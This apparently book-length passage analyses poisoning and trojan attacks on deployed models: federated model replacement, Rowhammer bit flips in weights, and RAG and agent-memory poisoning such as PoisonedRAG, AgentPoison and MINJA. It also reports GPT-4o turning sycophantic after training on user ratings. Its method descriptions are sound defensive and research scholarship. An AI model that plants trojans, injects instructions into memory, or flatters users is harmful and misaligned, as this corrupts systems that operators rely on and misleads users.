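A predictive keyboard can also learn in use. In *federated learning*, each phone sends weight updates to a server that combines them, so a company can improve its keyboard without collecting what people type. In each round the server sends the current weights $w_t$ to $m$ devices, chosen at random from all $N$. Device $i$ trains on its own data and arrives at weights $u_i$. The server then averages the changes:

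$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(u_i - w_t)$$

The number $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves in each round. With 100 devices and $\eta = 1$, each device contributes a hundredth of its change to the shared model. An attacker who only trains his own phone on poisoned data therefore has little effect, and updates from the other devices soon undo it.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found a way round the averaging. The attacker controls everything that happens on his phone, including the weights it sends. He trains a trojaned model with weights $w'$ and works backwards to find what he should submit so that the server ends up with $w'$. When the shared model is nearly finished, the changes from honest devices mostly cancel out, and the answer is roughly

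$$u = w_t + \frac{N}{\eta}(w' - w_t)$$

Putting this into the averaging rule gives $w_{t+1} \approx w'$. In the example, the attacker multiplies his change by a hundred and the server divides it by a hundred. This attack is called *model replacement*. An attacker who doesn't know $N$ or $\eta$ can increase the multiplier from round to round and see how well the trojan works.

They tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 participants, 10 of them active in each round. The trojan made the model classify green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. They also tested it on a model that predicted the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of them active in each round. Here the attacker chose how the model would finish a particular sentence. In both cases, a single malicious update immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without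 affecting accuracy on the main task. Poisoning the data on the same device instead had no effect.

These triggers are ordinary features of a scene or a sentence, so people can set off the trojan without knowing it, as with the earrings. However, the image results come from a narrow test. For each trigger, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. They also arranged the data so that no honest participant had any pictures with the trigger.

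After the attack, honest training gradually removed the trojan. Continued training therefore gives an attacker more opportunities but also repairs some of the damage. Trojans lasted longer when honest users' data updated the same weights less often. One built on the common phrase "like driving" faded relatively fast, though it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Trojans built on rare sentences lasted longer, because a phone updates the weights for a word only if its owner has used that word.

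An attacker with several devices can try again whenever the server picks one of them. For image classification, controlling 1% of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. For word prediction, controlling 0.01% of participants, or eight people out of roughly 80,000, was enough for an average success rate of 50%. The server would have picked one of those eight about once over the experiment's 100 rounds. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants data poisoning would take, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results section.

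Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that federated models go on learning "throughout their deployment", so a malicious participant always has another chance to be selected. They also argue that the server can't simply look for suspicious updates. An individual update can reveal what somebody typed, so many designs use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined result. Where the server can inspect updates, the attacker can add a penalty to his training that keeps his update looking normal.

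### How realistic are the attacks on phones?

It is easy to simulate an attacker who controls one phone in a hundred. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) examined what gaining that control would take in a real product. They name Google's keyboard, Apple's speech recognition and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank as users of federated learning. Earlier attacks had assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of devices, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations.

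They estimate that an attacker could tamper with the data on at most about 0.1% of devices. Changing the updates requires breaking into each phone's operating system, so they put that limit at about 0.01%. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a large network of hacked ones or compromise a popular app, and then keep up with every change in the keyboard's software. People with those skills and that access could make more money by stealing passwords. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gives them unusual knowledge of how such systems run and some stake in the answer.

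Within these limits, they measured how far an attacker could lower a model's overall accuracy when the server used plain averaging:

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

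Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for poisoned data, but less so for altered updates. They also call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service, and two of the results in the last column are worse than that.

Their case is stronger when the server takes simple precautions, such as shrinking any update that exceeds a size limit. With defences like this, attacks from up to 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. However, plain averaging was the only method they found in use at the time.

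Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that make a model worse in general, so none of this directly tests the trojans of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. A limit on the size of updates should weaken an attack that exaggerates its update a hundredfold. But an attacker whose devices are chosen repeatedly can stay under the limit each time, and a trojan needs to change the model's answer on only a few inputs. The word-prediction attack also needed just 0.01% of participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible. That is eight devices in a system with 80,000 phones, and 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million at their price, in a system with a billion.

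*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice than a slower attack, in which several malicious participants send trojaned updates over many rounds and need no special privileges.

Federated learning among companies, such as banks or hospitals, may involve fewer than a hundred members, all bound by contract and using professionally maintained software. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in that setting. They also argue that altered updates are unlikely there, but that assumes the members can be trusted. A dishonest member would have far more influence than any single phone.

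### Test batches and user ratings

Some image classifiers adjust themselves to the inputs they are processing. When a camera moves from sunshine into fog, the model receives pictures that differ from those it was trained on. It can compensate by recalculating the average value of its features over the latest batch and classifying each picture relative to that average. Other versions also take a few training steps on the batch, without labels.

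If a deployed model compares each picture with the average of its batch, one person's picture can affect the answer to somebody else's. Suppose a model processes ten pictures at a time and calls a picture a stop sign if a certain feature is above the batch average. The average is normally 4, so the model recognises a real stop sign with a value of 5. If an attacker replaces another picture in the batch, with a value of 4, with one whose value is 24, the average rises to 6. The model now misses the stop sign, although nobody has tampered with that picture or with the model's training. The attacker needs to get his picture into the same batch, which is plausible for an online service that processes many customers' pictures together but much less so for a car with its own camera.

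Whether this attack counts as data poisoning depends on what the model keeps. If the model takes training steps on the batch, its weights change and the attack is data poisoning at test time. If the model only recalculates an average and then discards it, the attack is closer to an adversarial example that harms a different input. An operator can limit the damage by resetting the model after every batch. If the adjustments carry over, the attacker can push the model a little further each time, as with the running mean.

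A language model's weights do not normally change during a conversation, but developers may keep conversations and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the next version. A user who coaxes the model into a false or harmful answer and then gives it a thumbs-up has supplied a training example with a misleading label. Its effect, if any, depends on how many other ratings there are and how the developer filters them.

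Users' ratings can help train a model that is already in wide use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become absurdly flattering. The company withdrew the update within days and later said that it had added a training signal based on users' ratings, which had probably contributed to the problem. There was no attacker, and a few people rating answers dishonestly would have had much less influence than millions rating them sincerely. But the update had passed the company's tests before release, so the checks between users' ratings and the public model missed a fault that users noticed quickly.

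Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less certain example. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning. Microsoft did not publish a technical account that would settle whether conversations also changed Tay's weights. Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it isn't a confirmed case of data poisoning.

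### What stands between use and the weights

Deployed systems differ mainly in how long it takes for an input to affect the weights, and in what happens to it on the way:

| System | When the weights or learned values change | What can stop bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign model with fixed weights | Only when the carmaker installs a new version | Whatever checks the supplier makes before release |
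| Spam filter | At each retraining, for example weekly | A test of each message's effect; fails against messages aimed at one future email |
| Running-mean detector | After each accepted input, in the extreme case | The radius, and a limit on false alarms |
| Federated keyboard | After each round of training | Averaging, and a limit on the size of updates |
| Classifier that adapts to test batches | With every batch | A reset after each batch |
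| Chatbot trained on ratings | When the developer releases a new version | Filters on the ratings, and tests before release |

A delay before new data changes a deployed model gives the operator time to check for poisoning. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and using it to estimate the false alarm rate before the detector learns from it. Federated systems often have a delay as well. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the model a phone uses for predictions is separate from the one it helps train, so a poisoned update does not immediately change what the user sees.

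But a delay helps only if the operator's tests can detect the damage. Those tests can catch a dictionary attack or a detector that has begun to reject honest traffic, but they are much less likely to catch a trojan or a message aimed at one particular email.

If the carmaker began to retrain the sign model on pictures from its customers' cars, it could no longer leave defending against poisoning to its supplier. The passer-by could poison the training data by putting his sticker on a sign and waiting for enough cars to photograph it.

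## Can a trojan be planted in a running model?

The trojan in the one-pixel classifier was a single weight set to 10 instead of 0. A computer running the classifier keeps this weight in memory. An attacker who could change it there could plant the trojan without touching the training data, the training run or the file that the vendor delivered.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes a way to plant a trojan in a running neural network. It was posted in September 2019, two months before the survey by Isakov and colleagues, which assumed that trojans must be planted before deployment.

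### How one bit changes a weight

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and some bits matter far more than others. Many deployed networks use eight bits per weight to save space. The bits $b_7, \dots, b_0$ then represent the whole number

$$-128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

and the weight is this number multiplied by a fixed step. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the bits are 00000101, which makes the weight 0.05. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 0.04. Flipping the second bit from the left changes it to 0.69, and flipping the first changes it to −1.23.

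Where accuracy matters more than space, a weight often has 32 bits. One bit gives the sign $s$, eight give an exponent $e$, and the other 23 give a fraction $m$:

$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+m)$$

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, illustrate the effect of single flips on a weight of 0.75, for which $e = 126$ and $m = 0.5$:

| Bit flipped | New weight |
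|---|---|
| Second bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about $2.5 \times 10^{38}$ |

An operating system normally stops one program from writing to another's memory, but an attacker can get round this with *Rowhammer*, which exploits a weakness in the hardware. Main memory holds each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. If a program accesses one row repeatedly, the electrical disturbance makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a few change value before the next refresh. The program accesses only its own memory, so it breaks no rule that the operating system enforces.

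### Finding the bits to flip

Rakin and colleagues call their method the Targeted Bit Trojan. The attacker prepares it on his own copy of the model. He first chooses the class he wants the model to output and finds the units in the second-last layer that most influence that class's score. Next he fits a trigger to those units, much as Liu, Ma and colleagues did, by adjusting the pixels in a small square until the units produce a value of about 10. He then trains only the weights that connect those units to the chosen class, using ordinary pictures with correct labels and pictures that contain the square and are labelled as the chosen class. Finally, he compares the weights before and after training to get a list of bits to flip.

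The trigger amplifies the effect of the flips. Suppose one flip raises a weight from 0.05 to 0.69, as in the example above. When the trigger drives the unit to 10, the flip adds 6.4 to the chosen class's score. In an ordinary picture where the unit has a value of 0.1, the flip adds only 0.064.

Rakin and colleagues tried this on a network with 88 million bits of weights, which classified small photographs into ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. These results are from a later revision of the paper:

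| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

The 84 flips lowered clean accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, which an operator might well notice, yet the abstract gives that number while also describing the altered network as having normal accuracy. The figure of 413 is a fairer measure of how many flips a hidden trojan needs, though even that many lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. On pictures of street numbers, the attack lowered another network's clean accuracy from 99.6% to 73.9%, a drop that could hardly have gone unnoticed.

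The attacker must know every weight and have a batch of test images, but needs no training data. Rakin and colleagues do not report running the attack on real memory. They relied on earlier research in which attackers had used Rowhammer to flip chosen bits.

### Overwriting weights with software

An intruder who already controls the machine can alter a model without Rowhammer. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who runs a program on the victim's computer, with administrator rights if necessary. The program searches the model's memory for a known sequence of weights and overwrites some of them. The paper demonstrates the attack on Linux and Windows against models that use TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. Windows protects the relevant memory, but the attacker can use the system's own functions to bypass this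 protection.

The attacker wants a small patch, because sending a whole model of up to 184 megabytes to the victim's machine could alert a system that monitors for unusual network traffic. He computes the patch in advance by retraining only the weights with the largest average gradients on stamped and mislabelled examples.

Changing 1,000 of the roughly 46 million weights in a photograph classifier, or 0.002%, gave an attack success rate of 92.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 92.2%. Changing ten weights in a detector of malicious PDF files gave a success rate of 93.0%, but the rate was already 54.1% before the patch, largely because half of the test files were harmless. The attacker also needs less data than a trainer would. With 1% of the training set and a larger patch, the trojan in the photograph classifier still worked 93.5% of the time.

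### From simulation to real memory

Rowhammer attacks are more relevant to the question of scope because the attacker doesn't start with control of the machine. But they work only if Rowhammer can flip the required bits in the memory chip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) tested this on real hardware in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* and found that earlier work had been far too optimistic.

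They hammered a 128-megabyte stretch of memory and managed to flip 381,962 bits, or 0.036% of the total. An operating system hands out memory in pages of 32,768 bits. The attacker can influence which page of memory will hold a given page of the model, but he can't move a weight within its page. He therefore needs a page of memory that has a weak cell in exactly the right position. Suppose each page has $m$ weak cells, scattered at random over $S$ positions. The chance that at least one of $N$ pages has weak cells in all $k$ positions he needs is about

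$$p_k = 1 - \left(1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{m-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}$$

Tol and colleagues set $m = 34$, with $S$ and $N$ both 32,768. The chance of finding a page that can flip one chosen bit is then practically 1, but it drops to 0.03 for two bits and 0.00003 for three. Their value for $m$ comes from a single page. The total for the whole stretch of memory implies an average of only about 12 weak cells per page, which would make finding two or three in the right places even less likely.

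This is a serious problem for the Targeted Bit Trojan, which changes only the last layer. In the smallest network that Tol and colleagues tried, the last layer fits into one page. The method required 44 flips, but they could make only one. The attack success rate fell from 95.4% in simulation to 4.7% on the hardware.

The paper's own method spreads the changes over the whole network, with at most one bit in each memory page, and adjusts the trigger and the choice of bits together. With this method, the same network needed ten flips out of 2.2 million bits. After hammering on real hardware, its clean accuracy was 89.0%, down from 91.8%, and the attack success rate was 92.7%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly better figures for the hardware run, but those match the simulation in its table of results.) A larger network, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, needed 1,475 flips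 and lost about seven points of clean accuracy.

Searching 128 megabytes of memory for weak cells took 94 minutes, but the attacker can do this before the victim loads the model. Each flip then takes 0.4 seconds of hammering, so ten flips would take about four seconds and 1,475 would take about ten minutes.

### One bit, and the bits around it

Li, Meng and colleagues reduced the number of intended flips to one with OneFlip, an attack on 32-bit weights in the last layer. Flipping the highest bit of an exponent could produce a weight of $10^{38}$ and wreck the model, so they look for a positive weight below 1 whose exponent would become 127 if one of its lower bits changed from 0 to 1. The flip then raises the weight to between 1 and 2, as when 0.75 becomes 1.5. Suitable weights are common. In a network for small photographs, 789 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer qualified.

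A weight of 1.5 is too small to decide the answer by itself. After picking the weight, the attacker therefore designs a trigger, a faint pattern that drives the unit feeding that weight to a high value. If the pattern raises the unit's value from 0.1 to 10, the unit's contribution to the score of the chosen class rises from 0.15 to 15.

*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* claims the first one-bit trojan for networks with smaller, whole-number weights. On a German traffic-sign classifier, the altered bit and the pattern together sent 99.4% of pictures to the attacker's class, compared with 3.3% for the bit alone and 4.6% for the pattern alone. Across four datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

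These averages describe a model in which exactly one bit has changed, but hammering usually flips more than one. In August 2026, Roy, Wang and colleagues, in *ROBBIN*, tested OneFlip on three memory modules from different manufacturers and counted all the flips that hammering caused. On one small network, OneFlip worked well with the first module, but clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 77.7% with the second and 64.2% with the third. Results for a larger network were poor with all three. The test did not use OneFlip exactly as published, because Roy and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and gave both a trigger of the same size in the same place. However, the loss of clean accuracy does not depend on the trigger.

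Their own method includes the stray flips in the attack's design. The attacker first maps the weak cells of the machine's memory. For each promising page of the model, he then tests up to 20 memory pages on his own copy of the model, applying all the flips each would cause, and keeps the one that helps the trojan most without lowering clean accuracy too far. Roy and colleagues report attack success rates of about 90% on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% for the unaltered networks.

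Much of that success comes from the trigger. When Roy and colleagues tested it on an untampered copy of the smaller network, the network misclassified 49% to 62% of pictures, depending on how the weights were stored. The trigger covers about a tenth of the picture and is already a fairly good adversarial example. The flips raised its success rate to 90% or more, so this attack is between an adversarial example and a trojan. OneFlip is much more clearly a trojan, because its trigger does little by itself.

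The victim trains nothing in any of these attacks. The attacker may train a separate copy, but changes the running model's weights by overwriting them or disturbing the electric charge that stores them. This is model poisoning outside training time. A definition that required a trojan to come from training would exclude the OneFlip traffic-sign model, although it behaves just like the trojaned sign model. This is another reason to define a trojan by its effect. Rowhammer can also cause a trojan during training without poisoned data. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) used it to corrupt the features that a network computes while it learns.

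### Has the attacker already won?

The five attacks assume different amounts of access:

| Attack | What the attacker has | Where it ran | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan (Rakin and colleagues) | The weights, some test pictures and a way to flip chosen bits | No hardware run described | None tested |
| Live trojan (Costales and colleagues) | A program on the machine, with administrator rights if needed; the weights and some training data | Linux and Windows | Windows memory protection, bypassed |
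| One flip per page (Tol and colleagues) | An ordinary user account on the machine, the weights and some test pictures | Intel computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory | Target Row Refresh on DDR4, bypassed; no error correction tested |
| OneFlip (Li, Meng and colleagues) | A program on the machine, the weights and 1,024 clean pictures | Intel computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory | Target Row Refresh, bypassed; no error correction tested |
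| ROBBIN (Roy and colleagues) | An ordinary user account, the weights and a map of weak cells | Intel desktop with three DDR4 modules | Target Row Refresh, bypassed; error correction not mentioned |

DDR3 and DDR4 are successive generations of main memory. DDR4 modules have a built-in defence called Target Row Refresh, which refreshes the neighbours of any row that a program accesses unusually often. Attackers get past it by hammering several rows in a carefully chosen pattern.

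For the most part, a live trojan matters little, because anyone who can alter a machine's memory has already compromised the machine. Someone with administrator rights could replace the weight file, falsify the model's answers directly or steal the customers' data. Costales and colleagues argue that a trojan hides what the intruder wants. Investigators who find malicious code can eventually work out what it does, but they may never learn from a few altered weights what the trigger was or what it was for. That explains why an intruder might choose a trojan, but the victim already had a serious security problem before it was planted.

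The reply is weaker against Rowhammer, because the attacker has not compromised the machine before he plants the trojan. He may have only an ordinary account, with no permission to access the model. On a shared cloud server, he could be another customer whose program uses the same memory chips.

The attacker still has to get onto the right machine, map its memory and know the model's weights. The carmaker's cars run only the maker's own software, so he would first have to break into one. He has a better chance against a cloud service that runs a public model on shared machines. Li, Meng and colleagues conclude that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models secret and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the same machine.

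Researchers who work on these attacks often disagree with people who worry about poisoned data over which kind of access is easier to get. *Deep TROJ* (2024) argues that causing faults in memory is more practical than getting into a training facility, and Li, Meng and colleagues say much the same. Neither paper gives figures on how often attackers get either kind of access. The researchers ran the experiments on their own machines, so the results show that such attacks are possible, but not that they are common. The Rowhammer experiments in the table also used image classifiers held in a computer's main memory, whereas large models usually run from the separate memory of graphics processors. Roy and colleagues leave language models to future work.

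### Protecting weights in memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. If one bit flips, the hardware normally detects the error the next time a program reads the data and flips the bit back (*Exploiting Correcting Codes*, 2019). That would undo a trojan that depends on a single flip. Such memory is uncommon in home computers, and none of the Rowhammer trojans in the table had to overcome it.

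But error-correcting memory is not a complete defence. *ECC.fail* (2025) used Rowhammer to flip bits on Intel servers with error-correcting DDR4 memory without crashing them. Two flips were often enough to make the hardware "correct" the data to a wrong value. The target was a cryptographic key, so it is unclear how well a trojan planted this way would work. In the error-correcting code studied, any two valid values differ in at least four bits, counting the check bits. A wrong correction would therefore usually change more than the one bit that OneFlip targets, though an attacker who planned for the extra changes might be able to use them.

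An operator can also avoid storing the model in weak memory cells. When Roy and colleagues kept it out of every page they had found vulnerable on one module, clean accuracy recovered to 91% and the attack success rate fell to what the trigger achieves by itself. The share of memory this makes unavailable to the model depends on the module, since between 7% and 61% of pages were vulnerable.

A more general defence is to check the weights while the model runs. The operator computes a checksum, a short number that depends on all the weights, and compares it with one from a trusted copy. An attacker can flip a bit between two checks, and frequent checks slow the model down. One published scheme saves time by covering only the highest bit of each weight, so an attacker can flip lower bits without being detected. Tol and colleagues estimate that covering every bit would add up to 40% to the running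 time of a small network. Checking the weights also misses faults elsewhere, such as in the code that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in that code in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, although their attack ruined the model's accuracy and did not plant a trojan.

Isakov and colleagues recommended encrypting weights in memory to prevent theft. Whether this would also prevent a trojan depends on the kind of encryption. With some methods, flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a whole block of data on decryption, so the attacker would probably damage the model but not control it. With others, it flips only the same bit of the decrypted weight, and an attacker who knows a public model can still choose which bits to flip. Encryption therefore needs an integrity check as well. Rakin and colleagues cite an earlier Rowhammer attack against Intel's secure enclaves, but they did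 not test their trojan on a machine with such protection.

Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory, so an operator who inspects a fresh copy of the weight file from the disk will find nothing wrong. Reloading the model also removes the trojan, if the machine actually reads the disk. Operating systems keep recently used files in memory to save time, and Tol and colleagues found that a restarted program can receive the same altered copy. The operator should save the contents of memory before reloading the model, because they may be the only evidence of the attack.

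## Is poisoning an agent's memory a training-time attack?

Rowhammer alters a model's weights in a computer's memory chips. An AI agent can also have a different kind of memory, a store of text about earlier work that it consults later. An attacker can plant a false entry in that store without changing the weights.

### How stored text reaches the model

A language model can draw only on its weights and its input. To give it newer or more specialised information, many systems keep a collection of documents, called a *retrieval store*, and add relevant passages from it to each question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

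A separate network, the retriever, turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with the question and compares the question's list with each text's, for example by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. If the lists had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would give a text at (0.8, 0.6) a score of 0.96 and a text at (1, 0) a score of 0.6. The system places the $k$ texts with the highest scores, often about five, in the model's input next to the question.

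An agent's long-term memory often works the same way, except that the agent writes it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the agent saves each request together with its reasoning. It later retrieves the records most similar to a new request and uses them as worked examples.

Let $M$ be the stored text and $R(x, M)$ the part that the system retrieves for an input $x$. The model then computes

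$$f\big(x \oplus R(x, M);\; w^{*}\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. An attacker who poisons the store changes only $M$, and the trained weights $w^{*}$ stay fixed.

### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants a system to give a false answer to a particular question, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. He can add a few texts to the store, perhaps by editing Wikipedia, but he cannot read the store or query the model. The retriever must select each planted text for the question, and the text must then lead the model to the false answer once it is in the model's input.

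These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question alone would score very high but would not supply an answer, so the attacker joins the question to a short, plausible passage that states the false answer.

Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in each of three stores. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% in one of 5.2 million and 91% in one of 8.8 million. Texts that met only one condition mostly failed. In the smallest store, the retriever always selected bare copies of the question, but they produced the false answer only 3% of the time. It never selected strings optimised to force the answer, which had a 2% success rate. The plausible passage alone succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever often selects a passage on the right subject anyway.

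The size of the store gave little protection. The five planted texts were about one in every 536,000 of its 2.7 million texts, but they competed only with others on the same subject and usually made up nearly all of the five texts the system retrieved. The attack's success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five texts, because the rest were clean. The test also favored the attacker because every question had a short factual answer. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

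### Poisoning an agent by talking to it

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) added a trigger. The attacker searches for a short phrase that moves any request containing it into a region of the retriever's embedding space where ordinary requests do not fall, and stores a few malicious records there. The agent retrieves those records when the phrase appears and otherwise behaves normally, much like a trojaned model, although the attack involves no training. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but the introduction gives 82% for retrieving the malicious records and only 63% for the whole attack.

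This attacker must be able to write to the store and must also get the phrase into a request. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, requires neither. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. Suppose hospital staff use the agent to look up records, and the attacker wants requests about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks ordinary questions about A and adds a remark that A's data are now under B. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning and saves the exchange. He then asks again with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. The agent keeps redirecting the requests because it copies its earlier records, and eventually it saves an ordinary-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B.

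On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the reasoning he wanted, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim went wrong. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for a shopping agent. MINJA depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account if each user has a separate memory, but an attacker with that access would have little need for MINJA.

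### Tests with a fuller memory

The attack is easier when the memory is nearly empty, because the agent has little else to retrieve. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of other users' harmless requests from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient records, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% on the shopping agent.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical agent and found a much steeper fall in success. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. With six genuine records in memory, two of them about the victim, those rates fell to 6.67% and zero. They rose again to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. The study used only one pair of patients and one question. Its agent also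 chose records by counting the letters that differ between two requests, whereas Dong and colleagues compared meanings. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital's millions of records to make the attack far harder. Size alone wouldn't ensure that, since the attack in *PoisonedRAG* worked on stores of millions of texts, and the hospital would need genuine records close to the victim's request.

In other attacks, the attacker never uses the agent and only leaves text where the agent will read it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack of this kind, which used web pages, because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory that discards duplicates would stop that attack.

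*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding test so far, removes that assumption. It added one malicious instruction to one tool result, such as an email the agent was reading, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. It tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, first with an empty memory and then in a harder version, where the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations and the tasks came from four different kinds of work. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted and, for the harder version, the share of runs in which it did so at least once.

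| Memory system | Tasks, empty memory, plain instruction | Tasks, empty memory, instruction tuned to the system | Tasks, harder version | Runs, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

These rates are far below the 90% or more reported in *PoisonedRAG*, but the attacker had a harder job because he did not know what the user would ask next. Storing the instruction was rarely the problem. Four of the five systems saved it in over 95% of runs even in the harder version, but they then retrieved it less often. A low success rate per task is enough for some attacks. An instruction to forward invoices to a stranger causes harm the first time the agent obeys it, and with Memora that happened in nearly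 half of the runs.

### Attempts in actual use

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to poison the memory of people's AI assistants for advertising. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt included a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

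The count measures attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. It does show that some people outside laboratories want to poison an assistant's memory. The companies didn't need their own access to the assistant, because visitors provided it by clicking.

### Poisoning, or a long-lived input?

People who call these attacks poisoning point to the order of events. The attacker plants an entry in the agent's memory before the victim asks anything, and can then leave. The entry persists, affects people he has never met, and in *AgentPoison* stays inactive until triggered. In these ways he resembles the dishonest trainer more than someone typing a jailbreak.

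Like a poisoned memory, an adversarial sticker on a stop sign is planted in advance and can persist. Somebody puts it there before the car arrives, and it may fool every passing car for months. But the sticker doesn't train the model that reads the sign, so being planted in advance and persisting aren't enough to make something a training-time attack.

The argument against calling memory poisoning a training-time attack is that no learning algorithm runs, the planted text reaches the model through its input, and deleting the entry removes the cause. Zou and colleagues state that they do not poison the training data of the model or the retriever. Dong and colleagues say that memory records serve as examples "during inference only", and give this as a reason why conventional trojan attacks do not apply.

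One could object that learning does take place. A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, "trains" by storing labelled examples, and it gives a new input the label of the stored examples closest to it. Adding a mislabelled example to that store is data poisoning. An agent that copies its most similar past records works similarly. If training meant any lasting change in behaviour caused by data, memory poisoning would count as a training-time attack.

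Poisoning an agent's memory is a test-time attack if training time means a period in which data changes the model's weights. This definition is useful because operators can use it to tell whether the model itself needs replacing. Under it, memory poisoning happens after deployment, so Isakov and colleagues' reason for leaving out poisoning does not apply. The classification changes if the operator later fine-tunes a model on the agent's saved work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which a prompt injection corrupts one agent while it produces training examples for another.

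Official lists classify memory poisoning under different headings. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, places *PoisonedRAG* under indirect prompt injection, as knowledge base poisoning, and treats the poisoning of training data separately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, covers the subject in several entries of its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The entry on data and model poisoning covers the data used for pretraining, fine-tuning and embeddings (the retriever's lists of numbers). The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses also includes poisoned retrieval stores, and the entry on prompt injection gives an altered document in a store as an example. OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning.

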